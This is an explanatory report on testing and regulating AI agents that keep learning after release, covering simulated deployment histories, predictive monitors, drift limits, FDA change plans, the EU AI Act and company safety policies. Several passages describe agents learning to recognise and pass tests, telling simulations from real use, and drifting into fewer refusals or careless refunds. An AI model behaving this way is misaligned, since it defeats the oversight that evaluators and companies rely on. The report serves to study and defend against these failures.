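Barez's imaginary CodeBot passes its tests before release. It refuses to write malware, gives little help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and CodeBot gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so it also learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise formal, systematic questions as tests and answer those more cautiously.

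An article in Lawfare distinguishes between learning that adds a new ability and learning that brings back behaviour the developer had removed. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* cites an example of the second kind, in which training on a small collection of web text turned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b into something like a base model. Someone did this on purpose, but it suggests that old behaviour can remain easy to restore after safety training.

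### The same limit at 2, 4 and 12 hours

*EdgeBench*, which gives agents at least 12 hours on each task, shows how much a result can depend on when the evaluator stops the test. For example, a rule might require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 45. This limit is invented, and the benchmark does not measure danger, but the scores in the table are the *EdgeBench* averages.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
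|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 39.3 |

In a two-hour test, all three models stay under the limit, but in a four-hour test Opus 4.8 exceeds it, and in an eight-hour test GPT-5.5 does too. The models' weights are the same throughout. A limit on a learning system therefore has to specify an amount of experience as well as a score.

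Evaluators can't safely stop a test early and extrapolate, because the smooth learning curve holds for averages across tasks, not for single tasks. On one formal mathematics task in *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored 50.6 after six hours. Opus was still at 50.6 after 12 hours, while GPT-5.5 had reached 66.7 after eight and 75.1 after ten. A dangerous ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, is more like a single task than an average of 134 tasks.

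Best-so-far scores like these are a poor measure of everyday reliability, but they are suitable for putting a limit on how dangerous an agent might be, because a single success may be enough to cause harm.

### When safety training was the last change

Safety training and testing used to be a developer's last steps, so no later step could undo them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage of safety work. An agent that learns in use goes through more training after those steps, aimed at doing its job well.

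Some developers remove dangerous material from the text a model trains on, but this safeguard, like testing, is weaker if the agent keeps learning after deployment. A frozen agent can still look up that material, but it can absorb only so much in one session, whereas a learning agent could study it for months. The vendor can filter what the agent learns from, but a malicious user could supply the material one harmless-looking piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete training file uploaded at once.

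Monitoring software has a similar weakness because developers tune it to the version of the agent they release. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that it may later raise false alarms about requests the agent has learned to handle, or miss new kinds of failure.

A vendor could repeat the safety training after every update so that it again comes last. Chan considers this impossible at full scale because that training is a massive and expensive part of building a model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* presents small, regular rounds as more promising, and adds that a vendor could use the same learning mechanism to correct a fault soon after discovering it. It is unclear whether methods that teach an agent new skills would correct its values equally well.

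### Running many simulated histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing an agent before release to see how it may change with use. Evaluators would start many copies of the agent from the same state and put each through a long simulated period of use. Over a simulated half-year, one copy of the company's assistant might deal with impatient customers, another might go through a database migration in May, and a third might receive misleading documents from an attacker.

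Evaluators can write the inputs themselves, which lets them test specific conditions. They can also simulate users who react to the agent's answers, or let the agent choose its own next step. The last two methods matter because an agent's actions partly determine what it experiences. For example, an assistant that gives undeserved refunds will soon meet more customers asking for them, and a fixed script would leave out this effect.

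At regular intervals, the evaluators pause the agent's learning and test its abilities and tendencies. Without the pause, the agent could learn from the test. Both Barez and Chan warn that an agent tested repeatedly may learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safer. If the agent learns by keeping notes, evaluators can easily avoid this by copying the notes, testing the agent with the copy, and then deleting the copy, so that the original notes contain no record of the test.

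The histories should show how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour, how easily an attacker could push a well-behaved copy into it, and whether the agent's abilities level off. Averages are not enough, because if nine copies lose nothing and one loses 30 points, the average loss is only 3. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that agents' losses of earlier abilities were concentrated in a small number of histories.

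The full procedure is still a proposal, but researchers have tried parts of it. In Zhao and colleagues' run of more than 800 harmless steps, the share of harmful tasks that the agent carried out rose from about 52 to over 55 per cent. This was a single history, so it can't show how much histories differ. A rise of 3 percentage points is also hard to measure. If each test used independent requests, an evaluator would need about 2,100 per test for such a rise to exceed the usual 95 per cent margin of error. Reusing the same requests across tests would reduce that number.

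### Forecasting the next change

Pacchiardi and colleagues would also use the simulated histories to train predictive monitors. Each history supplies examples that combine the agent's state at one moment, the experience that followed, and its measured behaviour afterwards. A monitor trained on these examples learns to forecast how a new agent will behave after a given set of experiences, without needing a theory of how the agent works inside.

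A monitor might use the company assistant's notes from March and the next 200 refund requests to estimate a 10 per cent chance that the assistant will start approving refunds without checking them. The estimate should be calibrated, meaning that about one in ten such warnings comes true. The company could then review the notes before the assistant handles the requests, whereas a retest would detect the problem only after it had developed.

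Forecasting further ahead is harder because later requests depend partly on what the agent does in the meantime. The monitor should therefore also warn when an agent's future behaviour is becoming less predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a precedent by Bigelow and colleagues, who used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context. The Bigelow study covers learning within a session but not learning through months of stored notes or weight updates.

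### Small differences and separate end states

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles, both familiar from the study of systems that change over time. The first is that tiny differences may grow. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states move apart exponentially, which is why long-range weather forecasts fail even though the physics is well understood.

Suppose the difference between two copies of an assistant doubles every ten sessions. A difference of 0.1 per cent grows about a thousandfold in 100 sessions, so by then the copies have little in common. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 33 sessions, because tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings.

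The other obstacle is that an agent may have several stable end states, called attractors. One copy of a customer service assistant might happen to save an early note that refunds bring good ratings. It then gives more refunds, gets more good ratings and saves more notes like the first. Another copy starts with a note about checking the refund policy, and its later notes reinforce that habit. If every simulated copy starts the second way, the evaluators will see only careful assistants and miss the other outcome. Chance can move an agent out of a bad state, but feedback from satisfied customers can keep it there.

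Either obstacle is easier to prove than to rule out. Two copies that diverge show sensitivity, and one copy that settles somewhere new shows another end state, but running any number of copies without seeing these results doesn't rule out either obstacle. An attacker can also search for inputs that the evaluators never simulated.

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue only that these problems are plausible in learning agents, and that their severity in any given system is an empirical question. They accept that no general-purpose learning system may be able to avoid them, but say it takes experiments to find out. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a forum post on research priorities, leaves that question open. Even if the problems are unavoidable, some forecasting could still work over short periods, as it does for weather. A monitor that is reliable for two weeks would still help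 a company that reviews its assistant every week.

### Designs that are easier to test

Developers could also choose ways of learning that make change more predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest four approaches, none of which they have tested.

A contractive update rule shrinks the difference between two copies of an agent that receive the same experience. If each update halved the difference, less than a thousandth of it would remain after ten updates. The drawback is that a lesson only one copy had learned would fade at the same rate, so the rule would make the agent predictable partly by making it forget.

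Developers could also change what drives the agent to explore. An agent that seeks out new situations will reach states that evaluators would otherwise miss, but small differences will affect it more. One that avoids surprise will be steadier but may settle into a state it can't easily leave.

Gated adaptation stops an agent from accumulating experience for longer than evaluators can reliably predict. If the harness clears the assistant's notes every month, evaluators need to simulate one month instead of six, but the company has to teach the assistant the same things again every month. A circuit breaker interferes less because it pauses or reverses learning only when a monitor detects trouble, but it won't act on problems the monitor misses.

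### How many histories are enough?

Suppose one history in 1,000 ends with an assistant that helps with break-ins. The chance that n independent simulated histories include no such case is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, that number has to fall to 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

or about 3,000 histories. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure with other numbers.

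| Share of histories that go wrong | 100 simulated | 1,000 simulated | 3,000 simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 26% |

If 3,000 histories produce no failure, the evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Among 100,000 customers, that rate would still allow up to 100 dangerous assistants. The calculation assumes that the tests detect every failure. If they miss half, the evaluators need about 6,000 histories to support the same claim.

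Running 3,000 histories of 12 hours each would take 36,000 hours of agent time, nearly as much as the roughly 38,000 hours behind all of *EdgeBench*'s results. Histories that each covered half a year of simulated office work would take far longer.

Evaluators may need fewer test requests if they measure near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test request would produce a harmful answer, even when the model's actual answer was harmless. They found that the highest of these probabilities, p, rises predictably with the number of requests. The logarithm of 1/p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

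For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance. If p is that chance, ln(1/p) falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the chance will be about 5 per cent for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 13 per cent for the riskiest of 100,000.

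Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They studied frozen models from 2024, and their method estimates risk per request rather than per agent history. Applying it to learning agents would mean measuring how close each simulated copy had come to harmful behaviour. That seems worth trying, since measuring 3,000 copies this way would give much more information than recording only that each one passed.

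### Whether the simulation matches real use

Neither calculation helps if real use contains something the simulation lacks. For example, an assistant might go wrong only when a manager is on holiday and a supplier changes its invoices. If no simulated history includes both, even 3,000 histories will not reveal the problem.

Models can also tell simulations from real work. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 distinguished real deployment data from synthetic versions of the same tasks 79 per cent of the time, up from 68 per cent for Opus 4.7. An agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it and so learn different things.

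One remedy is to base the simulation on real records. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replaying earlier users' conversations and having the new model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 92 per cent of cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 54 per cent. The paper also reports that models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the replays as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests.

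Outside evaluators rarely have private conversations to replay. OpenAI found that WildChat, a public collection, gave surprisingly accurate predictions in their place.

Replaying recorded conversations is the best-tested part of the approach, but it tests only a single reply. The recorded user can't respond to what the new model writes, so a replay doesn't show what would happen next or what the agent would learn from it. Simulated users can respond, but they are less realistic. Evaluators will probably have to combine the two, for instance by starting from a real conversation and simulating the user's later replies.

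### Testing again during use

An alternative to forecasting is to repeat the release test at intervals. This measures the agent people are using, and it works no matter how unpredictable the agent is. The main problem is that there may be too many agents to test. Chan imagines that every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day, so evaluators could test only a tiny sample. Staff time is also limited, since a vendor's auditors may already be busy with its next model.

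A retest should compare the agent with the version that passed the original test. If each of 20 updates lowers the agent's score by half a point, each drop looks harmless when compared with the previous version, but the total loss is ten points. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to the software that plans a self-driving car's movements, scores every update against the starting version. It also counts the individual cases that got worse, which an average can hide, and repeats the training with a different random seed to distinguish the effect of update order from chance.

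The tasks in a retest have to make the agent use its stored experience. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* counts anything that can be reactivated later as part of an agent's state, but a skill that no test task loads will not affect the score.

Vendors could instead test each update before it takes effect. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, such checks agreed with results on new episodes only about 56 per cent of the time. Stricter acceptance criteria led to fewer visible setbacks but did not make the checks more accurate. When the rules of a job change, strict criteria may also keep an obsolete rule in force by rejecting the update that would replace it. Testing every update is therefore a weak safeguard unless the tests reliably predict how the agent will perform in later work.

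### Testing with made-up memories

Before release, evaluators can give an agent a synthetic memory store as large as the one it might have after six months of use, then test the agent as usual. This takes much less work than simulating those six months. For example, they could check whether an assistant refuses fewer requests when it has 500 notes about completed jobs.

Mallen, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, doubts that a store of notes written by evaluators can stand in for a real one. In real use, each note influences the work that produces the next, and the agent keeps some notes and drops others. A store written in one afternoon has the right size but lacks the effects of that long selection. If an assistant gradually prunes every note that slows it down, its store will become one-sided in a way that the evaluators may not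 think to imitate.

Synthetic memories are good for testing a known worry but unlikely to reveal an unexpected one. Redwood Research suggests, for example, planting bad values in a made-up memory store and observing whether they spread. Mallen calls the risk of values spreading speculative, since no clear example exists yet.

### Limiting how far an agent can change

A vendor could also limit how much an agent changes. Barez proposes drift bounds, under which an agent has to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, or be tested again. Choosing the distance is difficult. Adding 1,000 customer addresses to a memory store hardly affects the assistant's behaviour, but deleting the instruction "ask before changing the live database" affects it a great deal, even though it is a much smaller change to the store.

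Measuring the agent's outputs is better, but averages can still mislead. A standard measure of how far new output probabilities p have moved from old ones q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Suppose an assistant's refusal rate for one dangerous kind of request falls from 99 to 1 per cent. For that kind of request, D is 4.5, which is very large, but if only one request in 10,000 is of that kind, this change adds 0.00045 to the average over all requests. If the assistant also starts to open 60 per cent of its replies with a greeting instead of 50 per cent, that adds 0.020, about 45 times as much. A limit on the average would therefore constrain the change in greetings much more than the drop in refusals.

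*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests limiting each response by switching to the original model when the updated one has moved too far from it. That would catch the dangerous request, but it would also block new behaviour the company wants. The post offers this method as a starting point for research.

A simpler approach is to restrict the kinds of change an agent can make. *ETA* (2026) describes a robot agent that can propose new skills and strategies but cannot rewrite its tools, controllers or safety rules. It also cannot store the coordinates of objects or reuse old positions, because these could be wrong the next time. A separate session tests each proposal against the current version on the same task, with the same random seed and budget. The system rejects any proposal that makes safety worse, and stores accepted updates with their origin, a version number and the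 data needed to undo them.

Restrictions of this kind are easier to design for picking up and placing objects than for office work, where a vendor can't list every harmful lesson in advance. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) also recommends limiting permissions, so that learning a new skill never gives an agent new authority. An assistant could then learn how to issue refunds without gaining the right to issue large ones. The paper treats checking how separate changes work together as an unsolved problem, and an assistant with 50 skills has 1,225 pairs to check.

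### Readable memory and output filters

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends designs like Claude Code, in which the agent writes its memories as text through visible actions. A filter can then check what the agent kept as well as what it read.

This makes many problems easier to find and fix, but reading the notes doesn't replace testing the agent. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, lessons that were individually harmless made agents carry out more harmful tasks, so a reviewer who approved each note would have missed the change. Readable memory may also become uncompetitive if agents learn much better through their weights. Being able to copy an agent's whole personality as a few text files is also a risk.

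Output filters examine what the agent does and block clearly harmful answers. They work the same way whether or not the agent has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that filters will remain useful but disagree with people who think they are sufficient, because filters may miss new abilities and tendencies or detect them too late. For instance, a filter could miss that an assistant has become careless about refunds, because nothing the assistant writes looks harmful.

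Chan suggests metamorphic tests, which check that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws by day and by night, even if the laws change. The company could check that its assistant applies the same refund policy to polite and angry customers, without updating the test whenever the policy changes. Chan says that nobody has yet applied such tests to continual learning, and that they are unlikely to be enough.

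Barez would check whether the features inside the model that produce refusals remain after each update. If researchers had identified 50 such features, checking them could be faster than trying thousands of prompts. Barez acknowledges that current methods describe a fixed model and that there are no mature tools for tracking how a model changes as it learns.

### Is a new kind of testing necessary?

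Some critics think that testing trajectories is only a new name for existing work, since developers already attack their models before release and train them on harmful data to find out what they could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but reply that current practice doesn't use information about the particular deployment. For example, training a model on malware shows that it can become dangerous, but doesn't show whether six months of sales reports and refund requests are likely to make it dangerous.

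Others object that thorough testing before release is already impossible, because users build their own agents around a model in ways its developer cannot foresee. The reply is that these agents also learn, at least within a session, so studying how they change is part of testing them. That is fair, but it requires more testing, because each harness may save and retrieve different lessons, and 3,000 histories in one harness are weak evidence about another.

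A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubts that deployment is the most dangerous stage. The commenter argues that training before release puts much stronger pressure on a model than the selection of text notes does, so if training did not produce a desire for power, ordinary use probably won't either. This argument is weaker if the developer worked hard to suppress such values in training but did nothing about them afterwards.

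This argument reasonably supports spending less on searching for agents that learn to seek power. It is less reassuring about smaller changes, such as refusing fewer requests or issuing refunds carelessly, which experiments have already produced with text notes alone. Evaluators could start with these smaller changes because they are common enough to appear in a few hundred simulated histories.

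## Rules for AI systems that change after approval

A regulator normally approves a product as it is on one day. If the product then changes every week, requiring a new application for each change would be unworkable, but without further checks people would be relying on an approval of a version they no longer use. As a compromise, regulators in the United States and the European Union let the maker describe certain changes in advance, so that the first approval covers them too.

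### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, calls such a description a predetermined change control plan. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a manufacturer submits the plan with its first application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the guidance's title now covers all AI-enabled device software, not just software that uses machine learning.

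*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists the three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, a manufacturer might sell software that marks possible fractures on X-rays and expect hospitals to buy new scanners. The first part of its plan would describe retraining the software on images from those scanners. The second would cover where the images come from, how the manufacturer retrains and tests the software, and how it tells users about a new version. The third would assess the benefits and risks, including how one change might affect another.

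The plan sets the pass mark before anyone sees a result. For example, it might require 95 per cent confidence that the software finds at least 90 per cent of fractures. If a new version finds 372 of 400 fractures in images it has never seen, it scores 93 per cent with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The lower end of that range is 90.5 per cent, so the manufacturer can release the new version. If it found 93 of only 100 fractures, the margin would be 5 points and the lower end would be 88 per cent, so it would fail.

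A plan can't cover changes that would make the device a different product. Using the same software to look for tumours, for example, would be a new use and would fall outside the plan. A version that failed the planned test would also fall outside it, as would a kind of retraining that the plan did not describe. For any of these changes, the manufacturer has to follow the FDA's ordinary rules, which require a new application if the change is significant.

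The guidance allows plans to include changes that software makes automatically, but most of the process resembles ordinary product development, in which the manufacturer retrains, tests and releases the software. An authorised plan is therefore not evidence that a device learns by itself. Some devices do adapt to their user in a narrow way. The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with only the user's weight and adjusts its doses from there. Retraining a neural network during use is a much bigger change, and there is no well-known example of an authorised device that does it.

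### The EU's exception for systems that learn

The EU AI Act has strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and certain AI in medical devices. Before a system goes on sale, its provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a system requires a new assessment. A later change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's declared purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documents for the first assessment. Recital 128, one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes. A general promise that the system will improve with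 use would probably not be enough, because an assessor could not test it.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 80 applicants from one university and 20 from another, and the company hires one in ten from each group. That makes eight hires from the first university and two from the second. If the tool learns from the number of hires instead of the rate, it will treat the first university as four times better and shortlist even more of its graduates.

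Providers also have to monitor their systems after sale. According to Recital 155, one purpose is to deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn. Monitoring matters because an assessor can approve a learning procedure without being able to predict everything it will produce.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation did not change the provisions on learning systems. It also requires the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

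Systems already on the market before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The regulation does not specify whether six months of learned notes count as a design change. A provider could argue that the design has not changed because the learning procedure has not, even if the system now ranks applicants quite differently.

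### Changes on the borderline

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a case in which a retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification, because the first assessment covered neither the new purpose nor the video data. CERRE is a research centre whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

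Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for different demographic groups. It might change the scoring weights and the cut-off through the vendor's settings, without touching any code. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. In each case, the classification depends largely on whether the first assessment covered the change. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly, which lets them avoid later assessments but makes the first one less informative.

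A change that is safe in one system can also cause trouble in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and a second uses the estimate to set alarm limits on the ward. For example, the alarm might use strict limits for patients with a risk above 10 per cent. If an update lowers one patient's estimate from 12 to 8 per cent, that patient gets looser limits. The new estimate may well be more accurate, but nobody has tested the alarm with it. The first program's change plan covers the update, and the second program has not changed, so neither has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

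### Assistants with no declared purpose

The company's coding assistant would not normally be high-risk. If the company built it into a tool that filters job applications, the company would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. Under the amended Act, the original vendor would have to supply documents, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly stated in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

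The law is less clear if the personnel department only asks the assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers of high-risk systems. That would be costly for CERRE's members, but the legal difficulty is real, because a general-purpose assistant has usually had no conformity assessment and so has no approved version or declared purpose to compare it with.

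Agents make this harder because they can choose their own intermediate steps. An assistant with access to personnel files might start ranking candidates as part of a larger task, even though nobody deployed it for that. CERRE finds the current rule poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

The Digital Omnibus created a list of codes for testing bodies. The code for systems that learn from their environment is in a category that excludes generative and general-purpose AI, and agentic AI has a separate code under emerging technologies. A body could therefore be qualified to assess agents without having shown that it can assess learning.

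### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, applies to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

A signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. It has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. For instance, further training or new tools might have made the model more capable, or customers might have started building it into different systems. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. It also has to update reports on its most capable models at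 least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models that have not changed.

OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that connects its practices to the Code and to California's law on frontier AI. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework requires updates if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise the risk. Connecting the company's assistant to a payment system might meet the second condition.

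Because the Code's test concerns effects, learning through memory could in principle require a new report, but the vendor would first have to notice the effect. If notes in memory gradually make one customer's assistant careless about refunds, the central model has not changed, and the vendor may never see those notes.

### When AI companies test again

AI companies' own safety policies cover models that no regulator has to approve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The nine include those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A threshold is useful only if something prompts the company to check whether a model has reached it.

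The table compares those prompts. It draws on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | What prompts an assessment | Where learning after release fits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A periodic report on the models that exist on a set date, and a review before staff start using a new model | The report assesses named models, not customers' copies with their notes |
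| OpenAI | A new frontier model or agent, a significant change in how people can use an existing one, an unexpected jump in ability after a small update, or a move from research to staff use to public release | Offering fine-tuning or a major new feature can count, but not each customer's later use of it |
| Google DeepMind | The first public release, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | It counts if it leads to such a version |

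None of these policies requires a new evaluation just because an agent's memory store or skill library has grown. Launching a memory feature might count as a significant change under OpenAI's framework, but evaluators would then test it at launch, when the store is empty.

Anthropic's 2024 policy came closer to measuring gradual change. It called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in getting results from a model. But the rule was about Anthropic's own work on the model, and a customer's assistant can change a great deal in six months without any such work.

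OpenAI has been revising its rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that in August the company called its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Further training would then need its own justification, just as a weight update after release would.

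The November policy adds a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The reviews should catch problems that appear between stages, but no review follows public release, so only monitoring would detect what an assistant learns after that.

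### METR's reviews of Anthropic's report

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR responded in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

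The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions. The review did not test learning after deployment, but its reasoning matters for agents that learn. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, anything that makes it more capable weakens the case for its safety. A company that checks capabilities only at set dates could miss this between reports.

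A second review, which had much more access, shows that thresholds can be hard to apply even on a fixed date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If experts with extensive private data can disagree about a few models, a threshold will be even harder to apply to thousands of customer copies.

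### Planning for tasks nobody has listed

The plan for the X-ray software works because the manufacturer knows what the software is for. Retraining changes the weights, but the new version still has to find fractures, and labelled images can measure whether it does. The company's assistant has no equivalent test, because in March it may learn to do a job that nobody mentioned in January, such as issuing refunds.

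Even without a list of future tasks, the vendor can specify how the assistant may learn, which would be much better than having no plan. A plan might let the assistant add notes about the company's data but not change its permissions or remove rules about human approval. Each month, someone would test the assistant with its notes loaded, compare the results with January's, and restore the last acceptable version if it failed.

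Restricting the kinds of notes would not be enough, because in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, lessons that looked harmless made agents carry out more harmful requests. The plan would also need limits on behaviour, and some behaviour is much easier to measure than the rest. Evaluators can count undeserved refunds, for example, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that AI systems escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on that risk even for a period of months. Without settled methods, a regulator can't set a meaningful pass mark for that risk.

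It is also unclear who would carry out the plan. The vendor has the model and the safety tests but may not have access to the customer's notes, and the customer usually can't run the tests. They would have to share access, or the vendor would have to supply a test that the customer can run on its own copy of the agent.

Specifying changes in advance currently suits single jobs better than whole assistants. If the company wants help ranking applicants, it could use a separate copy of the assistant with fixed weights and a reviewed set of notes that the copy can't edit. Changes to that copy would follow a plan like the one for the X-ray software, while the ordinary assistant kept learning from code and sales reports. The ranking copy would miss some useful lessons. The arrangement would also depend on the ordinary assistant declining managers' requests to rank applicants, and that behavior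 could change with use.
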